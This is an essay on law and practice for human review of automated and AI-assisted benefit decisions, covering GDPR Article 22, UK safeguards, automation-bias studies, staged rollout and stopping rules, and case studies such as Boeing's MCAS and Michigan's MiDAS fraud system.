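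Pasquale thinks the comparison with an assistant fails because a human clerk applies legal reasoning to a world she has some experience of, while a language model predicts words. He also points to Australian law, where a minister who has a duty to consider people's submissions must understand them herself. In *Tickner v Chapman* (1995), the court held that a minister could not rely on someone else's summary. Pasquale would make exceptions for simple, low-stakes decisions, such as a fishing licence, if people can appeal to a human.

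The Regulatory Review raises the more practical objection that a model's explanation of its answer may not match what produced the answer. American courts already reject an agency's decision if the stated reason is only a pretext, and a model can create the same gap between stated and actual reasons without anyone intending to deceive. In the humanities grants case, the acting chairman did not know that ChatGPT had written the reasons on his list.

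Pasquale's argument about experience proves less than he suggests. A claimant mainly needs to know why she lost so that she can answer, and she can learn that from a text whether or not its author has ever been poor. It matters more whether the stated reason is the actual one, because otherwise she may collect evidence against a point that played no part in the decision. Whether machine-written reasons count should therefore depend on how the official reached the decision. If a referee reads the evidence, decides and then has a model draft the text, the reasons are the referee's own as long as she checks that they match her thinking. If the model produces the decision and the referee signs it after five minutes, she has probably adopted reasons she could not defend without the model.

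Mistakes in these texts can also be hard to correct. Experts warned in press reports that Pasquale cites that Nevada's courts cannot substitute their own judgment for the referee's. An invented fact might therefore survive an appeal if the referee missed it. Samaha doubts that auditors could reliably measure how carefully an official thought about a case.

The model is easier to test. Suppose it recommends stopping a payment and gives a missing payslip as the reason. The agency can add the payslip to a copy of the file, change nothing else and run the case several times. If the model still recommends stopping the payment, either something else was enough on its own or the missing payslip had no effect. Either way, the claimant could send in the payslip and still lose the payment, so a letter that mentions only the payslip would mislead her.

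## Keeping a person responsible for the decision

Many of the strictest rules on automation apply only when no person takes part in the decision, so an agency can try to avoid them by having an official approve whatever the software proposes. An early rule of this kind, a French law of January 1978, barred courts from basing a judgment of someone's behaviour solely on automated processing, according to Rijo's *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026).

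Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards. A benefits agency would normally need such a law. The regulation's preamble mentions fraud monitoring as a possible purpose, but the claimant must at least be able to give her side, challenge the result and have a person intervene.

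### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR still applies to a decision signed by an official if the official only rubber-stamps the system's output. Europe's data protection authorities wrote in 2017 that human involvement must be meaningful, not token. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court applied the same idea to Uber, finding that its staff had played little more than a symbolic part in dismissing drivers whom software had flagged for suspected fraud.

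The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

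In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the applicant's score was low. Otherwise, the duty to explain the score would have fallen on the lender, although only SCHUFA, the credit agency, had the information to do so. The CJEU also held that Article 22 of the GDPR is a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it.

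Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling depends on a finding of fact about how banks behaved. The judges did not set a percentage of cases in which officials must follow a score for it to count as the decision. If a vendor scores claims for the benefits agency and officials stop the payment in 97% of flagged cases, the score is probably the decision, whatever the contract calls it, but if they stop it in only 30%, it probably isn't. An agency that doesn't record how often its officials disagree with the software cannot tell whether it is breaking the law.

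The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22 as part of a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that this would turn the prohibition into a permission with conditions. The change would also let a company call automation necessary for a contract even when a person could have made the same decision. An early draft from the Council, which represents the member states' governments, appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council announced an agreed position on the package on 21 October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026), but the European Parliament must also agree before the package becomes law.

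### Britain's four safeguards

Britain has already made a similar change. On 5 February 2026 the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025) replaced Article 22 of the British version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. An organisation may now let software alone make a significant decision, meaning one with a legal or similarly significant effect. The main exception is for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity, which it can use in this way only with explicit consent or under strict public-interest conditions. (A public body still needs legal power for the decision itself.)

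In return, Article 22C requires four safeguards. The organisation must:

1. tell the person about the decision
2. let her make representations about it
3. let her obtain human intervention
4. let her contest it

Article 22C doesn't require a benefits agency to offer any of these safeguards before it stops a payment. They also apply only if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision. If an official took a meaningful part, the claimant gets none of them under this law, even if the software's output largely determined what the official did. She may have a right of appeal under benefits law, but Article 22C doesn't even entitle her to learn that software was involved.

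A lot therefore depends on how "meaningful" is defined. Ministers can define it by regulation, with Parliament's approval, and could in principle declare a brief check sufficient. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, sets a stricter standard for automated decision-making (ADM). It requires the reviewer to have training in the system's limits and risks, access to the relevant data, and the authority to change the result. The review must cover every case and come before the decision takes effect. Spot checks are not enough, because the decisions they miss have had no human involvement.

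The draft is weaker on simple software. When software automatically applies a rule that a person has already set, the ICO does not count this as a decision by the system. It gives the harmless example of a shop that accepts only certain payment cards, but a broad reading of the exclusion might also cover income averaging like Robodebt's. A claimant could answer that averaging analyses her earnings and so goes beyond applying a rule. The final text may settle this. The ICO still described its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming in *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on advertising dated 13 November.

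The ICO has also looked at practice in recruitment, though not in public benefits. It spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*. Most of them thought their software only supported decisions. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager whose training told him to review every candidate. He read the applications the software had marked green, looked at some of the amber ones, and glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classed the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager had entered them himself.

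Officials reviewing fraud flags might do something similar by studying the doubtful cases and confirming the highest scores at a glance. Only the claimants with the highest scores would then be entitled to the four safeguards, and nobody outside the office would know who they were.

### Asking whether the machine works

English public law gives some protection when Article 22C does not apply. In 1976 the House of Lords decided a dispute between the education secretary and Tameside council. The newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, which select pupils by ability, and abandon an approved plan for comprehensive schools. Teachers were threatening not to cooperate, so the education secretary doubted that the council could select the pupils before the school year began and ordered it to carry out the plan.

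Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not established whether the council could manage without them. He lost the case, and lawyers now call the duty to take those steps the *Tameside* duty to inquire.

Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that this duty covers AI-assisted decisions. If AI materially influences a decision, reasonable inquiry should cover the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. The extent of the inquiry would depend on the statute and on how heavily the authority relies on the system. In the fraud check, an official could read every page of a claimant's file and still be ill-informed if she did not know that 72% of flags fall on honest people. She would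 not need to test the system herself, but the authority, which bears the duty, would have to do so and give her the results.

The courts have limited the duty to inquire. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), a case about where to rebury Richard III, the High Court held that it is mainly for the authority to decide what to investigate and how far. Even if further inquiries would have been sensible, a court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. An agency that had tested its system on 59 honest claims would probably meet this standard, although 299 would have been much better. An agency that had never asked for an error rate might fail it.

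Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, doubts that this standard is strict enough when AI contributes significantly to a decision. He suggests more searching review when such a decision puts fundamental rights or other important interests at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard is strict enough, because the more a decision relies on a system, the more important information about the system's reliability becomes to deciding rationally.

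A judge could adopt Huq's version now without departing from any precedent, but it protects an agency with a poor test report nearly as much as one with a good report. Craig's version would distinguish between them, though judges would have to evaluate statistics to apply it. The Court of Appeal did some of this in the Cardiff facial recognition case, when it ruled that the police could not rely on their vendor's assurances. But that ruling rested on the duty to prevent discrimination, and no equivalent duty covers errors that affect everyone equally.

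The British Home Office uses two AI tools in asylum cases, one to summarise interviews and the other to search policy documents about applicants' home countries. An official still decides each claim, so the four safeguards probably do not apply, and the duty to inquire matters more. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) concludes that no one has adequately assessed how the tools affect the quality of decisions. If a summary leaves out part of an account of torture, the official who relies on it may not realise there was more to consider.

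### A warning label or a duty to test

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed a sentencing judge to consider risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool whose maker kept the weighting of its factors secret, even from the court. Prosecutors said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The scores in his sentencing report rated him as highly likely to reoffend. The judge mentioned them and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison.

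The Supreme Court upheld the sentence. Loomis could check the public records and his own answers that went into the scores, and the trial judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without them. For future cases, the court required a written warning with five points:

- The maker keeps secret how the tool calculates its scores.
- Nobody has yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population.
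- Some studies have raised the question of whether it rates minority offenders too high.
- Such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment.
- The developers designed it for prison and probation services, not for sentencing.

The court also ruled that judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Judges may use the scores as one factor in deciding whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision, but in practice that question is hard to separate from whether to imprison them.

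A judge can do little with even an honest warning that a tool may overrate minority offenders, because it does not show whether a score of 8 out of 10 should have been a 7 or a 4. An official handling fraud flags would learn more from being told that about 72 in 100 flagged people have not committed fraud than from a page of general cautions.

In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), Canada's Supreme Court placed responsibility for assessment tools on the institution that used them. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving two life sentences, objected that the prison service had assessed him with five psychological and risk-assessment tools that nobody had shown to work for Indigenous prisoners. A statute required the service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that the information it used about prisoners was as accurate as possible. The majority held that the service had breached this duty because it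 had known of the concern since 2000 and had kept using the tools without looking into it.

The court did not find that the tools were biased, and it rejected Ewert's constitutional claims. It left the service to do the research or, if necessary, stop using the tools. This approach is a better model for a benefits agency than the Wisconsin warning, because an agency, unlike an individual judge or official, can commission a study. Its weakness as a precedent is that the duty came from a statute about prisons, and many benefits statutes contain no similar duty.

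### How often reviewers catch mistakes

All these rules assume that a person who is free to disagree with a machine will notice when it is wrong. Ben Green tested that assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 such policies. Green concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies call for, and that a promise of human oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty systems. He proposed instead that an agency show evidence that its form of oversight works before it adopts the system, and then submit that evidence to public review.

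The studies Green relied on predate most of today's AI tools, but later experiments mostly support him. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases along with advice from ChatGPT. All the doctors had 20 hours of AI training. Half received sound advice on every case, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic accuracy and the second 73.3%. If the errors lowered accuracy only on the three cases that contained them, the second group scored about 23 points lower than the first on those cases.

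Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles and a chatbot they could consult. The researchers had secretly set the chatbot to answer some puzzles correctly and others wrongly. In the first experiment, access to the chatbot raised people's accuracy by 25 percentage points when its answer was right and lowered it by 15 when its answer was wrong. People who consulted the chatbot overruled its wrong answers only about a fifth of the time. Paying them for correct answers and giving them feedback improved their results but did not eliminate the problem.

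Wrong advice can also introduce a prejudice that the reviewer did not have. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose job candidates from equally good CVs. Without AI, or with neutral AI, participants picked candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured candidates of one race, participants favoured them too, up to 90% of the time.

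Most of the people in these last two experiments were not professionals, and nobody's income depended on their answers, so real officials might be more careful. But the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reported in 2025 that, in an experiment, 1,400 human-resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy followed discriminatory advice as readily as fair advice.

The best contrary evidence comes from *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, 2023), which found that 1,345 Dutch civil servants deferred no more to an algorithm than to a human expert who gave the same advice. The civil servants may have been warier than usual because of a recent Dutch scandal over wrongly accused childcare-benefit recipients. The finding also does not show that they caught errors. An agency would have the same problem if a human expert flagged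 the claims and was wrong 72% of the time.

### Nine minutes a file

Reviewers also need enough time for each claim. Suppose the agency's two fraud reviewers can together spend 3,200 hours a year on flagged claims. With 6,800 flags a year, they have about 28 minutes for each, which might be enough to read a file and call an employer. If conditions change and the system starts to flag 20% of honest claims, there will be 21,500 flags a year and about 9 minutes for each.

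| False-flag rate | Flags a year | Share of flags on honest people | Minutes per flag | Reviewers needed for 28 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3,860 | 51% | 50 | 1.1 |
| 5% | 6,800 | 72% | 28 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 11,700 | 84% | 16 | 3.4 |
| 20% | 21,500 | 91% | 9 | 6.3 |

The reviewers have the least time per file when the system produces the most false flags. At a 20% false-flag rate, more than nine flags in ten are wrong, and the reviewers who are supposed to catch them are rushing to clear the queue. If they miss an error, they are held responsible for the decision. Madeleine Clare Elish has called this position a "moral crumple zone", because the person nearest the system absorbs the blame despite having little control over it, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

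The agency can avoid this by fixing the review time per file instead of the number of flags. It could set a minimum of 28 minutes and send the reviewers only the 6,800 highest-scoring claims. It also has to decide what happens to a flag that nobody reviews. If the payment stops anyway after 30 days, every backlog becomes a batch of fully automated decisions. If the flag lapses instead, the agency keeps paying claims it hasn't reviewed, which gives it a reason to hire a third reviewer.

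### Signs that the review is nominal

Near-total agreement with the software is the best-known warning sign that reviewers may not be checking its flags carefully, but its meaning depends on how often the software is right. If 98% of flags were correct, careful reviewers would confirm about 98% of them. In the fraud check, only 28% are correct. If reviewers confirmed 95% of its 6,800 flags, they would confirm 6,460, including more than 4,500 against honest people.

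The time a reviewer spends on each case can show whether a person considered it. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had signed off on more than 300,000 claim refusals over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the process only sped up payment for routine procedures, but 1.2 seconds is too short to read a medical file.

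Sometimes the reviewer cannot depart from the output, as with the hearing officers in Idaho who could not change a care budget. More often she can, but doing so takes extra work. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Jacob Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check AI suggestions in a labelling task. Those who had to correct each error they reported accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to report it. A form that lets reviewers confirm a flag with one click but requires a written justification to clear it will probably have the same effect. The agency should ask for a sentence of reasons whether the reviewer confirms the flag or clears it.

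Human review works in some places. In Allegheny County's child-protection office, a technical fault made the screening tool show staff some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared those scores with the ones the tool should have shown. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when its score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They had information the tool did not use, such as what the caller had just told them, and experience of doing the job themselves. Reviewers who see only the score and the data behind it have neither advantage, and if an agency automates everything else, its staff may lose that experience too.

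Even poor review can be worth paying for. In the earlier calculation, reviewers covered their cost if they caught 3.7% of the false flags. This answers Green's first objection but not his second, because a legislator who would accept the fraud check if reviewers caught 80% of false flags might well reject it if they caught 4%.

The agency can measure how often reviewers catch mistaken flags by taking claims it has already investigated and knows to be honest, marking them as flagged, and mixing them in with real flagged claims. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. If the reviewers clear 40 of 50 planted files, their true catch rate is probably between 66% and 90%. If they clear only five, the agency should treat every flag they confirm as an automated decision and give the claimant the rights that apply to automated decisions.

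## Introducing the system in stages, watching it and repairing harm

Tests on old claims cannot show how the fraud check will perform once claimants, employers and officials start reacting to it. The agency can learn this at less risk by letting the flags affect more people only as the evidence improves. At each stage, someone other than the manager responsible for launching the system should have the power to stop it.

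### Four stages

| Stage | What a flag does | What the agency measures | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial run beside officials, six months | Nothing, and officials do not see it | False flags in a random sample of claims, overall and by group, and the officials' own errors on the same claims | The audit unit, which decides whether to launch |
| Limited launch, one claim in ten | An official reviews the claim | Planted files that reviewers clear, minutes per file, unanswered letters, successful appeals | The audit unit or the head of appeals, without the project manager's consent |
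| Widening, doubling the share each quarter | An official reviews the claim | A monthly random check, and any change in the software or data | Nobody has to, because a failed check suspends the system automatically |
| Expiry after two years | Nothing, unless the agency renews the system | A full retest and a comparison with claims screened by hand | The minister, by not signing the renewal |

In the trial run, officials must not see the flags, because they might start agreeing with them and bias the comparison. The limited launch then shows what the trial run could not, such as how many honest people ignore a letter. It also limits the damage. If the false-flag rate turns out to be 20%, a launch covering a tenth of claims wrongly flags 490 people in a quarter, compared with 4,900 for a full launch. The agency should pick the tenth by lottery, since a project manager who picks a district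 will tend to pick an easy one.

Before launch, the agency should write down the conditions for expanding the system's use, such as three consecutive monthly checks without a failure. If the system keeps meeting them and its share of claims doubles each quarter, it will go from handling a tenth of claims to all of them in a year.

An expiry date stops a system that nobody has reviewed, which would otherwise keep running. Officials may come to renew it out of habit, so the renewal form should include new test results, and the retest should start early enough that a good system does not lapse by accident.

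### Aircraft and the limits of testing

Aviation regulators have long had to approve machines whose worst failures are too rare to show up in a test. Under American and European rules, a failure that would destroy a large airliner must be "extremely improbable", which regulators take to mean about one in a billion flight hours. They based this number on the accident record, which once showed about one serious accident per million flight hours. Roughly a tenth of those accidents, or one per ten million hours, came from faults in the aircraft's systems. Regulators assumed that a plane might have 100 possible failures of this kind, so they divided that rate by 100.

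By the 3/*n* rule, demonstrating a rate of one such failure per billion hours would take three billion test hours without one. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need more than 340 years to log those hours.

Manufacturers therefore have to argue from the design. If two independent sensors each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. This calculation doesn't hold if a single cause can make both fail. Ice can block both sensors, for example, and two computers with the same programming mistake will fail together.

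The Boeing 737 MAX passed this process in 2017. Its new software, MCAS, could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so one bad sensor could trigger it repeatedly. Boeing had rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two grades below catastrophic, and regulators tolerate major failures ten thousand times as often as catastrophic ones. For that rating, Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. A congressional committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic.

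Boeing employees did much of the certification work on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Such an arrangement is defensible because the company's engineers know the aircraft best and the FAA could not hire enough people to repeat their work. However, Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, and key FAA engineers did not learn of the change.

In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia. The FAA then estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. Another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia less than five months after the first crash. The two crashes killed 346 people.

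In December 2020, Congress required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. The law also requires the FAA to check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates certain safety findings. Company engineers still do a lot of the certifying, but the FAA must now approve each employee who certifies on its behalf.

A benefits agency doesn't need a target of one in a billion, since wrongly stopping a payment does less harm than a plane crash. But it relies on the same multiplication. If the fraud check flags 5% of honest claims and reviewers miss a fifth of those errors, the agency wrongly stops payments on 1% of honest claims. If reviewers see only the software's score and the data behind it, they will tend to make the same mistakes as the software, and the share wrongly stopped could be close to 5%. A vendor's assumption about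 how carefully officials will review flags is like Boeing's assumption about pilots, and the agency should test it with its own staff.

### Medical devices after they go on sale

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices throughout their use. The riskiest devices need approval before sale, based on evidence that they are safe and effective. For most devices of moderate risk, including most AI software, the manufacturer only has to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, which often requires no new clinical trial.

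After that, manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, normally within 30 days. The deadline is five working days if they must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. Manufacturers start most recalls, though the FDA can order one. When the recalled product is software, manufacturers usually correct it rather than take it back.

Harm from a medical device is reported only if somebody notices it and connects it with the device. In 1986 Congress's auditors found that hospitals had reported fewer than 1% of device problems to the FDA. Four years later Congress required hospitals to report problems in some cases. An agency that waits for complaints about its automated fraud check will likewise miss harm that nobody notices or connects with the check.

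For a fraud check, the most useful part of this model is how it handles updates. A manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes along with the device. The plan describes the changes, how the manufacturer will test each one, and what harm they could cause. The manufacturer then needs a new application only for significant changes outside the plan.

The agency could put such a plan in its contract. The vendor might be allowed to retrain the model each year on recent claims, as long as the new version passes the original test on fresh claims and the old version stays available. Adding a new source of data, such as bank records, would fall outside the plan, and the system would have to return to the trial run.

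### A rule for stopping

Suppose that each month the agency draws claims at random and has officials investigate them without seeing the flags, until it has 200 honest ones. It then counts how many of the 200 the system flagged, and suspends the system if the count is 16 or more. At the accepted false-flag rate of 5%, the agency expects 10. If *f* is the true rate, the chance of a suspension is

$$\sum_{k=16}^{200}\binom{200}{k}f^k(1-f)^{200-k}$$

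This is about 4% if the rate is still 5%, and about 86% if it has risen to 10%. Moving the threshold changes both.

| Suspend at | Sound system (5%) stopped in a given month | Sound system stopped at least once in a year | Rise to 8% caught at the next check | Rise to 10% caught at the next check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 flags | 13% | 81% | 74% | 94% |
| 16 flags | 4% | 42% | 54% | 86% |
| 18 flags | 1% | 14% | 34% | 72% |
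| 20 flags | 0.3% | 3% | 18% | 53% |

A 4% chance of a false alarm each month adds up to 42% over twelve months. After two false alarms, managers will want to raise the threshold to 20, but the rule would then miss a doubling of the error rate nearly half the time. A larger sample works better. With 400 honest claims a month and a threshold of 30, the rule stops a sound system in about 2% of months and catches a rise in the error rate to 10% about 96% of the time.

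It also helps if a suspension causes little disruption. The software can keep scoring claims as it did in the trial run, with no effect on anyone, while officials check a second sample. If that sample is fine, the suspension will have delayed the agency by only a few weeks.

With the threshold at 16, the rule would detect the earlier example of drift, from 5% to 8%, after just under two checks on average. By then the system would have wrongly flagged roughly 460 extra people, compared with as many as 2,940 under a yearly test. This would require about 2,450 investigations a year. At 28 minutes each, they would take more than a third of the two fraud reviewers' time, so the agency would probably need to hire someone.

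As with testing before launch, an overall sample can miss a fault that affects a small group, so groups such as casual workers need their own monthly samples.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency had no rule of this kind when it introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The agency was short of money. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that it had owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010. State auditors also thought it had overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments.

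MiDAS was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", as a judge put it in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. It followed fixed rules that the agency had written:

1. It compared claimants' records with their employers' wage reports and flagged discrepancies.
2. It sent the claimant a questionnaire, with 10 days to answer online or 14 by post.
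3. If no answer came, it recorded a finding of intentional fraud. Some multiple-choice answers had the same result, even if the claimant wrote that she had not meant to mislead anyone.
4. It sent notices of the finding, which the claimant had 30 days to appeal.
5. It demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, then intercepted tax refunds. The agency could also take part of the person's wages.

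An earlier ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan describes another fault. Like Robodebt, the system in that case averaged people's income, though over a quarter.

The agency had also replaced its old questionnaire with one that no longer set out the facts behind the suspicion and did not warn people that failing to reply would count as fraud. Many had stopped claiming benefits long before. Patti Jo Cahoo last received payments in June 2013. The agency posted a questionnaire to her online account in May 2014, and a year later MiDAS recorded a finding of fraud against her because she had not replied. The agency demanded $7,095 plus a penalty of $28,380. She admitted that she had been deleting its emails, as one might expect of someone who no longer claimed benefits.

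An agency witness testified that an examiner had made the findings against another claimant, Kristen Mendyk. But the computer's log included the word "batch", which marked automatic steps, and showed stages changing within seconds between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

### The error rate

The 93% error rate that many accounts give for MiDAS comes from the state's first review, which covered 22,427 cases (FOX 17, *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions*, 2016). *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) gives results for all 62,784 unappealed findings.

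| Who made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The reversals total about 44,100. The percentages are shares of fraud findings, so they are comparable to the 72% of the fraud check's flags that fall on honest people, not to its 5% false-flag rate. The state's figures do not show how many honest claims MiDAS did not flag.

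In most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to defraud anyone. The system was therefore better at finding overpayments than the headline figure suggests. But it could not judge intent, which was the justification for the penalties, because nobody had programmed it to.

Involving an investigator halved the share of bad findings but still left it at 44%, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that human review will fix a bad system. Staff could apply the same rules as the computer, including the rule that silence meant fraud. The investigators may also have received harder cases.

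### Sixteen months of warnings

If 85% of MiDAS's fraud findings were already wrong in the first month, the agency would have found about 17 errors by checking 20 findings at random. Instead, it let MiDAS make fraud findings by itself for 22 months.

Warnings about Michigan's MiDAS system came early. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes a decision of 29 April 2014 in which an administrative law judge threw out a fraud finding and blamed "a glitch in the agency's new MiDAS system". The claimant had truthfully reported quitting his job, but MiDAS apparently had no access to the report. In other cases the system could not read claimants' faxed documents because the agency stored the scans elsewhere. A consultant's report of May 2014 mentioned missing records from the old computer. A state audit covered by FOX 17 (2016)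 found that more than 26,000 appeals of all kinds were waiting for a judge by April 2015.

The agency stopped the automatic findings in August 2015, more than fifteen months after that first decision. If the wrong findings came at a steady rate, about 23,000 of them date from those months.

A later ruling in *Cahoo* by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan describes warnings from inside the agency. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the agency's policy unit, testified that he had advised against the fraud rules and that nobody acted on his advice. The director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, said she had been unaware of any "issues" with the system, although she ended the automatic findings after staff told her the system was finding fraud too often. When the U.S. Department of Labor wrote in September 2015 that a computer may not make fraud findings, the agency replied that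 it could find no such limit in the regulations.

Haim (2024) argues in *The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence* that outside controls work only at the margins, because courts step in sporadically and look at individual errors, and assessments before launch miss how a system changes once officials use it. Haim would rely more on continuous evaluation inside agencies. In Michigan, judges reversed one finding after another while the system kept running, which supports Haim's criticism of outside controls. But people inside the agency also knew about the problem and could not make the director act. Internal monitoring therefore needs either a threshold at which the director must act or a monitor who reports to someone else.

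The agency also had a financial reason not to look closely. MIRS reported that the agency's fund for penalties and interest grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years.

### Who paid

Claimants sued in federal and state courts, and a federal suit settled first, in 2017. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) says that trained staff would review all potential fraud cases and that the agency would delay collection during appeals. Michigan later banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer identifies.

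In *Cahoo*, five claimants sought damages from agency officials and the companies that helped build MiDAS. In 2019, the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit let a due process claim proceed, which alleged that the agency had cut off benefits without notice or a hearing. The court answered the argument that the computer was responsible by writing that "MiDAS did not create itself".

Four years later the same court ruled for the two remaining officials in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* (FindLaw). Officials are immune from damages unless they broke clearly established law. By then the trial judge had refused to let the claimants represent everyone affected, and it had emerged that none of the four still in the case had lost ongoing payments. Each had received notices and a chance to appeal months or years before the agency took any money. The court found no precedent that clearly forbade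 this procedure and did not decide whether the notices were constitutional. Someone whose weekly payments had stopped overnight would have had a much stronger case.

The companies had less protection. Fast Enterprises, which built the system, said it had followed the agency's instructions in good faith, but the trial judge rejected that defence in 2021 because state law required the agency's representatives to examine claims. Fast had also promised in its contract that the system would comply with the law. CSG, a consulting firm, had suggested that an examiner review the computer's decisions, but it had also helped draft a specification for a system that could decide "without staff intervention". The judge left a jury to decide whether the companies had caused the harm, and those claims were still pending in 2023.

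The state case led to compensation. Grant Bauserman had appealed on time against a demand for $19,910, but the agency took his tax refund anyway. It later accepted that he had been entitled to all the benefits he had received, and returned what it had seized. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held 4–3 that people can claim damages from the state for violations of its constitution, unless the constitution leaves another branch of government to enforce the right or another branch already provides an adequate remedy. A benefits appeal was not an adequate remedy because Bauserman was complaining that the agency had taken his property without a fair procedure.

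Justice David Viviano, dissenting, argued that only the legislature may create a right to damages, and that the majority gave it no guidance on what would count as an adequate remedy. His worry about vagueness is fair, but the ruling lets a legislature avoid such lawsuits by setting up a decent compensation scheme, which would also be quicker. Claimants elsewhere may not be able to bring similar lawsuits. The Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2022) notes that the US Supreme Court had just "all but eliminated" damages claims based directly on the federal constitution.

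The state settled for $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024, nearly nine years after the case began. Bridge Michigan (2024) reported that about 3,200 people shared the money, each getting more than they had lost. Almost 10,000 people had come forward, according to WXYZ's *3,000+ Michiganders will finally be reimbursed after wrongfully accused of unemployment fraud*. Claimants had to sue within six months of when the agency first took their property, and the State of Michigan (2022) acknowledged that a 2019 ruling on this deadline had reduced the number who qualified.

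### Repairing a mass error

Only 4,955 of the fraud findings from those 22 months, about 7%, went through an appeal. An agency that corrects errors only for people who appeal would therefore leave most errors in place. To find everyone affected, it needs a record of which software version and rule produced each decision, and to reach them it needs current addresses. When Michigan wrote to Mendyk in 2016 to say it had reconsidered her case, the letter came back as undeliverable.

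Once the agency knows that a rule is faulty, it can cancel every decision that depended on the rule, then reopen the ones it can prove. Michigan reviewed its cases one by one and finished two years after it had stopped the automatic findings. Cancelling all 40,195 computer-only findings would have immediately cleared the records of about 34,200 people, assuming one finding per person, but about 6,000 valid findings would have lapsed until staff could establish them again. That seems justified, though less clearly so for findings that involved an investigator, since more than half of those held up. The agency can also cancel a fraud finding and its penalty without giving up its claim to money overpaid through an honest mistake.

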